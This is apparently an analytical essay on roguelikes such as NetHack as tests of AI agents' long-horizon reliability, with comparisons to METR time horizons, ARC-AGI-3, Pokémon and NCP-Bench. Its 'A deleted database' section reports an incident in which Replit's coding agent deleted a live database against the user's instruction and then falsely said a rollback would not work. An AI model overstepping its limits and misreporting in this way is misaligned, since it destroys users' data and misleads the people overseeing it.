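| Soldier ants live on level 6 | No | Only if the program builds level 6 the same way again |

The potions and the first staircase stay the same because NetHack shuffles the descriptions and builds the first level before the player's first command. It builds each deeper level when the character arrives, and by then the player's actions may have changed which random numbers come next.

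The developers of another roguelike, *Dungeon Crawl Stone Soup* (DCSS), had this problem when they added seeds. According to DCSS's *What is seeding?*, dungeons generated from the same seed should be identical. But a player who doesn't take the stairs can get an entirely different level 11, according to a post on the DCSS forum. The only practical way to copy a whole dungeon was to always build all the levels in the same order.

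### Five runs with a searchable log

*PRO-LONG* tests memory between runs on a fixed seed. The harness adds every observation, action and result to a text file without summarising, and a coding agent searches the file with programs. Five successive runs make up a "lifetime", and the file grows throughout. Each run can last up to 20,000 actions. After a death, the prompt includes a notice that a new attempt has started from the same seed and an instruction to use what the agent learned before.

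The researchers compared this agent with one that had no log but could write its own notes to files. They scored both by BALROG progression, the share of human games won after reaching the same depth or experience level.

| Model | Lifetimes with and without the log | Mean best of five with the log | Mean best of five without it | Highest run with the log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 10 each | 24.5% | 13.5% | 40.8% |
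| Kimi K3 | 15 each | 11.3% | 5.1% | 37.9% |

The log roughly doubled the mean best score for both models. It gave only a modest advantage in the first run, when there were no earlier deaths to learn from. The best first run, by GPT-5.6 with the log, reached 25.7%.

### Why the best of five rises without learning

An agent with a 5% chance of winning each run has a 1 − 0.95^5 ≈ 23% chance of winning at least one of five, even if it forgets everything between runs. In general, if *p* is the chance of success in one run and the runs are independent,

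chance of at least one success in *k* runs = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

The same is true of progression scores. If an agent has a one-in-five chance of scoring 20% on each run and otherwise scores 2%, its average score is 5.6%, but its best score in five runs averages 14.1%. That is slightly above the 13.5% that GPT-5.6 reached without the log, so the 13.5% is no evidence that GPT-5.6 learned anything from its deaths in that condition.

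*PRO-LONG* also contains a real example from ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games whose rules the player has to discover. GPT-5.5 with the log averaged 41.2%, and its best-of-five score was 60.1%. The gap between agents with and without the log widened as the researchers counted more runs, even though nothing carried over from one run to the next. A widening gap on NetHack is therefore not enough to show that the agent learns from its earlier runs.

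A better test is whether later runs score higher than earlier ones. If agents learned nothing, the best run of a lifetime would be equally likely to come first, last or anywhere in between. The researchers report that several lifetimes with the log began with one or two runs below 5% and later reached 20 to 40%, while lifetimes without it mostly stayed low. This suggests that the log helped later runs. The average score at each position in the lifetime would measure the effect more directly than the best score so far, which cannot fall.

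The highest scores are weaker evidence of learning. Kimi's best score in 75 runs with the log, 37.9%, came late in a lifetime. But even without learning, there would be a 40% chance that the best run was the fourth or fifth in its lifetime.

The number of runs also matters when comparing agents. The researchers compared GPT-5.6's best first run, 25.7%, with the previous published record of 20.6%, set by GPT-6 Astra on the plain BALROG harness. GPT-5.6's score is the best of ten runs, while GPT-6 Astra's is the best of five. If the two agents were equally good, the one with ten runs would have the higher best score two-thirds of the time. The 40.8% is the best of fifty runs, and the best of fifty would beat the best of five from an equally good agent 91% of the time.

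### How much could be knowledge of one dungeon

With GPT-5.6, the log raised the mean best-of-five score by 11 points. Some of that gain probably came from better memory within each run, since the log already helped a little in the first run. The rest could have come from general lessons about NetHack or from knowledge of that dungeon. The researchers did not test the agents on a new seed after a lifetime, so dungeon knowledge could account for anywhere from none to nearly all of the gain.

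A simple model shows how knowledge of the dungeon could produce a gain of this size. Suppose an agent's character has an 80% chance of surviving each level, or 95% if the agent knows the way to the stairs. Suppose also that the agent learns the way on some of the upper levels during its first run and plays no better anywhere else.

| Levels known after the first run | Chance of reaching level 11 in each later run | Chance that at least one of five runs gets there |
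|---|---|---|
| None | 11% | 43% |
| 1 | 13% | 48% |
| 4 | 21% | 66% |
| 6 | 30% | 79% |

If the agent knows six levels, its chance of reaching level 11 at least once in five runs is 1.8 times as high as if it knew none. GPT-5.6's two mean scores have the same ratio, but they measure progression, not the chance of reaching a given level. If only the first level repeats, a map helps little. *PRO-LONG* does not report how much of the deeper dungeon stayed the same between runs.

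Even a repeated first level could help in other ways. If a useful wand is there, the agent can fetch it at the start of every later run, and a potion it has identified will keep the same description.

General lessons could also explain a large gain if one bad habit causes most early deaths. An agent that always dives too early might double its score after learning that lesson. If its deaths have many different causes, it would learn little from five of them. With a hundred equally common causes, for example, avoiding five would prevent only 5% of deaths.

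*The NetHack Learning Environment* shows that agents can learn particular dungeons. In its experiments, neural networks trained on only a few seeds did well on those seeds and poorly on 100 new ones. The gap was narrow with at least 1,000 training seeds. These networks learned by changing their weights, not by reading a log, so the result shows only that the risk of learning particular dungeons is real.

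To separate general lessons from knowledge of a particular seed, an experimenter could run the agent on a new seed, giving it its completed log in some runs and an empty log in others. Any improvement with the completed log would have to come from general lessons. If those lessons raised the chance of reaching level 11 from 11% to 21%, detecting the difference reliably would take about 180 runs with each log.

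### When every run has to succeed

The best of *k* runs is a sensible measure when failures do little harm and someone can recognise a success, as when a player makes many attempts at a speed record. If every failure matters, the relevant measure is the chance that all *k* runs succeed, which is *p*^*k* if the runs are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*.

| Chance of winning one run | At least one win in five | Five wins in five | Ten wins in ten |
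|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 23% | 1 in 3.2 million | practically zero |
| 50% | 97% | 3% | 0.1% |
| 90% | over 99.9% | 59% | 35% |
| 99% | over 99.9% | 95% | 90% |

An agent that wins half its runs looks almost perfect when scored on the best of five, because it has a 97% chance of winning at least once. It would win all five only 3% of the time.

*The NetHack Learning Environment* uses the stricter standard, under which the game is solved once an agent wins ten runs in a row without a retry, on unseen seeds and with a random role and race. An agent has to win about 93% of its runs to have an even chance of doing this. By contrast, GPT-6 Astra's win on its third attempt was a best-of-three result.

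### Too little experience of the late game

An agent that trains by playing full runs gets most of its practice on the first few levels. If it had an 80% chance of surviving each level, it would reach level 11 in one run out of nine, level 26 in one out of 265 and level 50 in one out of 56,000. It therefore has the least experience on the deepest levels, even though a death on level 50 loses far more progress than a death on level 2.

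The first experiments with *The NetHack Learning Environment*, in 2020, show how severe the problem can be. Each agent trained for a billion steps. When the reward was the game's score, the Monk reached dungeon level 5.4 on average and level 11 at best. In a separate task, agents were rewarded for finding the Oracle, a landmark in the upper half of the dungeon, but only one Valkyrie did, by luck. According to the acknowledgements, 863,918,816 simulated characters died during the project.

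The controls can also limit an agent's experience. *Scalable Option Learning in High-Throughput Environments* (2025) points out that an agent that cannot eat will starve, which limits how far it gets. In one standard set-up, agents can give the command to eat but often lack the key for choosing the food. The researchers worked around this by picking an available item at random.

Recorded games could supply the missing experience, but the human games that Hambro and colleagues released don't include the commands that players typed, although they do cover the late dungeon. Their second collection, of games played by AutoAscend, includes the commands but little of the late dungeon.

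In 2023, *NetHack is Hard to Hack* tested how well neural networks could learn to play by copying the bot AutoAscend. AutoAscend averaged dungeon level 3.1, but none of the networks trained on its games averaged deeper than 1.4. Reinforcement learning raised the best average score to 1,551 points, compared with 8,556 for AutoAscend. Adding more recorded games brought diminishing gains, and a network with twice as many parameters did worse. The researchers trained each network for only 48 hours on one graphics processor, so the results do not show what much larger training runs could do.

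A researcher could also start training runs from saved positions deep in the dungeon. *The NetHack Learning Environment* forbids reloading during tests but sets no restrictions on training. Someone first has to produce such positions, and AutoAscend rarely gets deep enough. Ryan and colleagues' search system finds winning paths on most seeds, so it could perhaps supply the positions.

### Forgetting during fine-tuning

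An agent can also lose late-game skills it already has. *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem* (Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues, 2024) studies the effects of further reinforcement learning on a trained network. The paper divides the game into near states, which the agent meets soon after starting, and far states, which it can reach only through the near ones. Training on near states changes weights that also control the agent's behaviour in far states, so it can get worse at situations it is not currently practising.

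One of their experiments used a simulated robot arm that had to complete four tasks in a row. The network could already do the last two but not the first two. While it learned the first two, it forgot the others, and its success rate on the final task fell to zero within 100,000 steps. When it later had to relearn them, its previous training gave it almost no advantage over starting from scratch.

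For NetHack, the researchers started with a network that had learned to copy the AutoAscend bot from 115 billion recorded steps. Playing a human Monk, the network scored over 5,000 points but rarely left the first level, even though AutoAscend often did. Ordinary fine-tuning made the network worse, and it did not recover.

Two of the remedies they tried add a penalty to the training objective when the network moves away from its original behaviour:

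penalty = average over states *s* of *D*(π₀(*s*), π(*s*)).

Here π₀(*s*) and π(*s*) are the probabilities that the original and current networks give each action in state *s*, and *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much these probabilities differ. The remedies differ in where the states come from, with kickstarting using the agent's current games and behavioural cloning using the expert's recorded games.

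Kickstarting worked best on NetHack and raised the score to over 10,000 points. Behavioural cloning came second. A third method, which penalises changes to the most important weights, helped at first, but performance later declined. Kickstarting's score is close to AutoAscend's average over all roles, but this agent played only Monks, one of the roles in which AutoAscend survives longest.

Kickstarting had trouble preserving the agent's skill at Sokoban, a side branch of box-pushing puzzles, because the agent's own early games never reached it. Solving the puzzles brings no immediate reward, but it gives the character equipment that helps later. The researchers started games from the point where AutoAscend had first entered the branch, and found that ordinary fine-tuning destroyed the skill. Behavioural cloning preserved it better than kickstarting by continuing to train on the expert's solutions.

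Both methods need a good original policy, because they can protect only skills the network already had and they also discourage changes that would correct the policy's mistakes.

### Results from 2026

*Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* trained two small language models with imitation and reinforcement learning. The models chose among 78 hand-written skills, such as exploring a level or fighting a monster. In the imitation stage, they learned from 1,024 games that a larger model, Gemma-4-31B, had played with the same skills. The table gives average progression, not the best of several runs.

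| Training | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-3.5-4B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.59% | 1.49% |
| Imitation only | 3.49% | 3.41% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 3.45% | 4.36% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 4.46% | 5.25% |

Each model did best with both kinds of training. The advantage over reinforcement learning alone is less certain for Qwen, whose results varied more between training runs.

After reinforcement learning alone, Qwen reached dungeon level 5.5 on average with skills, but only 1.5 when it had to choose single commands. Part of the difference is that the skills contain useful NetHack strategy. They also let the model cover more of the dungeon with the same number of decisions, so it gets more practice beyond the first level. Even the best combination averaged only level 5.9, and the researchers write that their results "do not come close to solving NetHack".

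Other work in 2026 gave agents better access to the game. *Revisiting the NetHack Learning Environment* argues that limits on what agents could see and do had hidden much of NetHack's complexity, and reports better results after changing them. In *Hierarchical Behaviour Spaces*, an agent with the full set of commands learned to enter a number before the wait command, so that a single wait lasted 99 timesteps while the character healed. Recovering from a bad fight this way takes far fewer decisions, which makes it easier for an agent to learn that resting is worthwhile.

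*Revisiting the NetHack Learning Environment* also states that no approach had made significant progress towards completing the game, but it appeared before GPT-6 Astra won in September. Astra could look things up while it played, so its win suggests that written knowledge can replace at least some of the late-game experience that agents trained by playing have lacked.

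## How other long tasks compare

GPT-6 Astra won NetHack in 37,140 turns. Meyerson and colleagues' voting system used a much weaker model to solve a puzzle that took 28 times as many moves, and it made no errors. The number of steps is therefore a poor guide to how hard a long task is. Difficulty also depends on whether the agent can undo an error, whether the error is visible immediately, whether chance or an opponent can upset a sound plan, and whether a single failure ends the attempt.

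The table compares NetHack with five other tasks, including METR's software tasks and the ARC-AGI-3 puzzle games. In the *Pokémon* role-playing games, the player trains a team of creatures to fight other trainers. *Can LLM Agents Stick to the Script?* (Ma, Yan and colleagues, 2026) presents NCP-Bench, which tests whether a model can narrate an interactive story without contradicting what it has already established. The row on live databases represents computer work on data that people are using.

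| Task | Length of one attempt | Can the agent undo an error? | Does the error show at once? | Chance or an opponent? | Does one failure end it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NetHack | Tens of thousands of turns | Partly, while the character lives | Lost hit points do, a wasted wish may not | Both | Yes, if the character dies |
| METR's software tasks | Minutes to days of human work | Usually, by editing the code again | Often, if a test covers it | No other agents | Rarely |
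| Changes to a live database | Sometimes one command | Only with a backup or a log of changes | Not always | Users keep changing the data | It can, without a backup |
| ARC-AGI-3 | About 10 minutes per game for a person | Yes, by resetting the level | Not always, because the rules are hidden | No chance events | No |
| *Pokémon* | Thousands of decisions | Mostly, since a beaten team recovers | Usually | Both | No |
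| NCP-Bench | At most 100 turns | No | Yes, an auditor checks every turn | A simulated player | Yes |

### Time horizons in software work

A programmer who breaks something can usually run a test, see it fail and edit the code again, and loses only time when a test catches the error. Version control, which stores earlier copies of the files, can restore yesterday's program.

METR summarises how well agents do such work in a time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it pays professionals to attempt most of the tasks and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. It then gives each agent six runs at every task and fits a curve of the form

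success rate = 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)^β),

where *t* is the human time for a task, *h* is the 50% time horizon, and β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

METR put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, at 12 hours. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. In May, METR warned that it could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours with the tasks it had. Its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), introduced a new suite that includes much longer tasks. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites a report by The Information that GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks of about a human work week, and that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months. The work-week figure is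 second-hand and presumably refers to 50% success.

The 80% horizon is shorter. Setting the success rate in the formula to 0.8 gives

80% horizon = *h*/4^(1/β),

which is a quarter of *h* if β is 1 and a tenth of *h* if β is 0.6. If GPT-6 Astra's 50% horizon is 40 hours, its 80% horizon would be somewhere between 4 and 10 hours for values of β in this range. This is a calculation from the curve, not a measurement. At 99% success the same range of β gives anything from about one minute to 24 minutes, which is why METR does not report a 99% horizon. It would need many more tasks, and they would have to be very short.

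The human times are also uncertain. As of January, METR (2026) had measured them for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the rest. Difficulty for AI also rises unevenly with human time. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyses 228 tasks and finds that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

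Agents do much worse on work that wasn't designed as a test. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October agents completed 46% of the company's own research tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight, compared with 23% and 13% in March. The October figures fit a 50% horizon of about two or three hours, compared with a work week on METR's tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam concludes from such data that benchmark horizons greatly overstate what agents can do in practice. The two sets of tasks differ in many ways, so the gap has no single explanation. But researchers can usually rerun a failed experiment, so agents can fall far short of their benchmark horizons even without permanent death.

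### How long a NetHack win takes a person

NetHack Scoreboard records the playing time of each game, which may include pauses with the game open. The player jonosmalls88 won 13 games between 2022 and 2024, in 8.4 to 34.9 hours each, with a median of 16.6 hours. Another experienced player, with 24 wins, took 19.9 to 36.6 hours per win, with a median of about 26. A NetHack win therefore takes about as long as the longest tasks on which METR has tried to measure AI performance.

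METR's curve predicts much better results on NetHack than most models have achieved. Lee describes GPT-5.2's horizon as half that of Claude Opus 4.6, or about 6 hours. With β between 0.6 and 1, GPT-5.2 should then complete 27 to 35% of tasks that take a person 16.6 hours. That would have been ten to thirteen wins in the 37 NetHack games that Kenny ran with it, but it won none.

This contradicts the time horizon less than it seems to, because the horizon is an average over many tasks. METR reports that GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, succeeded every time on about a third of tasks lasting 90 minutes to three hours, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. NetHack may be one of the tasks that GPT-5.2 always fails.

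A horizon of 40 hours would predict that GPT-6 Astra succeeds in 56 to 71% of tasks as long as a typical NetHack win. Its one win in three attempts is compatible with that. But in five runs on the plain BALROG harness, Astra never got beyond 20.6% progression. An agent with a 56% chance of winning would lose five runs in a row less than 2% of the time. Death was permanent in both set-ups, so permanent death alone cannot explain the difference. Astra's own harness, its notes and the reference material it could consult are more likely causes, although limits on the length of a benchmark run may also have mattered.

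### What could explain the gap

The lack of an undo is an obvious explanation for most models' poor results. The models may also read the map badly, lack practice at the game, or look weak only because the human times they are compared with come from experts. Each explanation predicts different results.

| Explanation | Prediction |
|---|---|
| No undo | The same agent wins far more often if it can go back to an earlier position |
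| Poor map reading | Better descriptions and route-finding tools help a lot, even with permanent death |
| Lack of training on the game | Practice at NetHack helps a lot, and other unfamiliar games are also hard |
| Expert human times | With the times of capable newcomers, a NetHack win lies far beyond the agent's horizon |

An experimenter could test how much the lack of an undo matters by giving the agent a fixed number of restores, each returning it to a point shortly before the fatal error. If fatal errors are independent and equally likely at every point in a run, an agent that wins 1% of its runs would make an average of 4.6 of them in a full-length run. Three restores would then raise its chance of winning to 32%, five to 68% and ten to 99%. An agent that repeats the same mistake after every restore would gain much less, and one that can't find the stairs would gain almost nothing.

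Map reading clearly matters for weaker models, since most of the small language models' games of *Rogue* ended with the character stuck or time running out. Qwen also got much deeper in NetHack with ready-made skills than with single commands, but those skills supply strategy as well as route finding.

The human times are somewhat suspect, but an experienced NetHack player is a fair baseline in some respects. METR's contractors have about five years of relevant experience on average and work on unfamiliar tasks, much as an experienced player explores an unfamiliar dungeon. The larger difference is in how often the humans succeed. METR averages only successful attempts, and jonosmalls88 won 13 of 157 games, excluding quick restarts. All of this player's games took 449 hours, or 34.5 hours per win, about twice the median winning time. The player with 24 wins lost less often and spent 29 hours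 per win. Neither figure includes the years it may take to learn the game. A professional who had never played NetHack would probably need hundreds of hours to win once, and GPT-5.2's failure at a task of that length would not be surprising.

### Hidden rules and a reset button

ARC-AGI-3 offers some evidence about the effect of a lack of training, since the player gets no instructions and has to discover the rules and the goal. Its mechanics are deterministic, and a player who gets stuck can reset the level, but this doesn't recover the actions already used. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, human testers attempted about nine games in a 90-minute session, and people can solve all the games.

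GPT-6 Astra scored up to 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3. At its highest reasoning setting, it used fewer actions than the median successful human on 96% of levels. Unfamiliar rules alone therefore do not prevent the model from playing well, at least in short games without chance events. NetHack's rules are also more familiar to the model than those of ARC-AGI-3, because its training data include so much writing about NetHack.

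Astra's score depends heavily on how the harness handles the model's earlier work. ARC Prize's Standard harness passes on only the notes the model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. At the highest reasoning setting, Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 98.6% with the Provider Adapter. Astra had the same ability to reset a level in both, so an agent that can undo its errors still needs a good memory of what it has tried.

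In a separate test with the *PRO-LONG* harness, Astra could also write programs. For a maze game with guards and moving patrols, it wrote separate programs to find routes, handle combat, predict the patrols, and compare its predictions with what it observed. A model that can turn a map into a program doesn't need to read the map as well at every step, which may also have helped Astra in NetHack. But an ARC-AGI-3 player who is wrong about a guard only has to reset, while being wrong about a cockatrice corpse ends a NetHack run.

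### Losing a battle in Pokémon

*Pokémon* resembles NetHack more closely, because the player explores a large world, manages supplies and fights battles that depend partly on chance. But when the whole team faints, the player loses some money and returns to a healing center. The creatures keep their experience, and the player keeps their items and story progress.

According to Google's 2025 technical report on Gemini 2.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro finished *Pokémon Blue* in 813 hours, and in about half that time on a later run. A person usually needs a few dozen hours. The model had trouble finding its way, and its harness supplied information from the game's memory and special helpers for planning routes and solving puzzles. With that help, it could lose time repeatedly and still finish the game.

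In NetHack, similar trouble with navigation would also use up food and lead to more encounters with monsters, and the character might die before the agent found its way. Poor map reading and permanent death can therefore each do more damage when the other is present. An experimenter who tested only better maps, or only restores, could underestimate both.

*Pokémon* normally lets players recover from defeat, but some choose to give this up in the Nuzlocke challenge, where a creature that faints counts as dead and the attempt usually ends when the whole team is lost. The world, controls and battles stay the same, so running one agent under both sets of rules would show how much of its success depends on recovering from defeat. The agent should know which rules apply, since the best play is more cautious when a fainted creature is gone for good.

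### A story that ends at the first contradiction

Ma and colleagues' benchmark allows no recovery, because the first confirmed failure ends the run. It turns the plots of 100 films into interactive stories, each with a list of initial facts and commitments such as "the betrayal occurs after the alliance is formed". A simulated player tries to disrupt the plot, for example by rushing to a later stage. After each reply from the narrator, an auditing model checks for three kinds of failure: contradicting a fact, breaking a commitment and ignoring the player's action.

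GPT-5.2 survived 20 turns in 42% of runs, the best result of six models. If the hazard was the same on every turn,

*h* = 1 − 0.42^(1/20) ≈ 0.042,

or about one failure in 24 turns. At that rate, it would survive 100 turns in 1.3% of runs and last 23 turns on average, allowing for the limit of 100. Its actual average was 33. Some stories may have been easier than others, or the hazard may have fallen as a story went on. Repeated runs of the same stories could help to separate these explanations, as they could for METR's tasks.

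To survive half its NetHack runs, an agent that faces 2,000 dangerous decisions per run can make a fatal error in only about one in 2,900 of them. GPT-5.2's failure rate in NCP-Bench was roughly 120 times as high, but that rate can't be applied directly to NetHack, because the benchmark's simulated player puts pressure on the narrator at every turn and even a small contradiction counts as fatal. Many errors in NetHack only lose the agent a few hit points. The NetHack program also keeps track of the world, so an agent that forgets a door is locked still can't walk through it, whereas a narrator in NCP-Bench that forgets this can describe the player walking through.

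The hostile player accounts for only part of the difficulty. GPT-4o-mini, an older and smaller model, completed 5 of 100 stories without a failure when the player was hostile and 19 of 100 when the player was cooperative, which correspond to average hazards of about 3% and 1.7% per turn. Human experts disputed only 4 of the 100 results they reviewed, so mistakes by the auditor explain few of the failures.

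Surviving longer can also mean making less progress. GPT-5.2 lasted about twice as many turns as DeepSeek-V3.2 but got through only 10% of the planned plot, while DeepSeek-V3.2 got through 15%. A narrator that moves the story slowly has fewer chances to contradict it, much as AutoAscend survives longer by staying near the top of the dungeon.

Ma and colleagues also tested HiAgent, a system that gives GPT-4o-mini a structured memory. The share of runs with broken commitments fell from 26% to 4%, but the share in which the narrator ignored the player rose from 13% to 38%. Some of that rise is expected, because runs that no longer end with a broken commitment have more time to fail in another way. But HiAgent's runs were only about a third longer, and the chance per turn that the narrator ignored the player roughly doubled, from 0.6% to 1.3%. Ma and colleagues suggest that the memory summarises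 the player's actions too coarsely. A NetHack harness that shortens its notes could cause a similar problem if it kept the plan but dropped the turn number of the last prayer.

### A deleted database

Software work is less forgiving when an agent has access to live data. In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with Replit's coding agent. By his account, he had told the agent to make no more changes without permission, but it deleted the project's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and almost as many companies. The agent then told him that a rollback could not restore the data, but he tried one and it worked.

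The loss was therefore recoverable, although the agent had said it was permanent. An agent that misjudges what it can undo may also make the opposite mistake and delete something because it wrongly believes a backup exists. Replit's chief executive apologised and announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones, so that an agent could experiment on data nobody depends on.

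The same deletion command is harmless on a copy, recoverable on a live database with a good backup, and permanent on one without. Whether an agent can undo an error depends on the environment it works in rather than the kind of task. Copying saved games protects a NetHack player as a backup would, without making the monsters any weaker. A human narrator could correct a contradiction and continue the story, but NCP-Bench's rules forbid it.

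The value of a backup depends on how many errors it can reverse. Suppose an agent makes 2,000 risky changes to live data, each with a 1 in 500 chance of a disaster. Without backups, it has a 2% chance of finishing without a disaster. If backups can reverse 95% of disasters, it has an 82% chance of avoiding permanent loss. The other 5% of disasters might include errors that nobody notices until the last good backup has expired, and messages that customers have already received. A restored database can also lack everything that users entered after the backup.

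### Stricter than real work, or only different?

A roguelike is arguably stricter than most of the tasks people use to judge AI agents. *Against the METR graph*, Witkin's criticism of METR's measure, quotes METR's own list of ways its tasks are easier than real ones. Very few of the tasks are punishing, few require careful use of a limited resource, and none involves another autonomous agent. NetHack combines punishing mistakes, scarce supplies and hostile monsters for tens of thousands of turns. In much office work, unlike in NetHack, a colleague or a test can catch a mistake, or somebody can fix it after a customer complains.

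NetHack is, however, easier than real work in ways unrelated to reliability. Its rules are fixed, its source code is public, its goal is clear, and the game waits while the player thinks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes November tests by METR that included tasks without such a clear answer. Models had to design new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. An agent could become very good at avoiding permanent death without getting better at such work.

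Real failures can also be worse than a character's death, which harms nobody and leaves the player free to start again. A player who wins 90% of NetHack runs is among the best in the world, but a payments system that permanently lost its records in one year out of ten would be unacceptable, even though its operators might be as reliable per decision as that player.

Roguelikes are stricter than the software tasks in METR's suite and much everyday programming, where an agent can make many mistakes and still finish. They are not stricter than work on systems without a working undo, where the acceptable failure rate may be far below that of the best NetHack players. Roguelike results are most relevant to this second kind of work, but the games test only some of the skills it requires. For example, an agent that retreats from a dangerous monster in time may still fail to check whether a backup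 ran.
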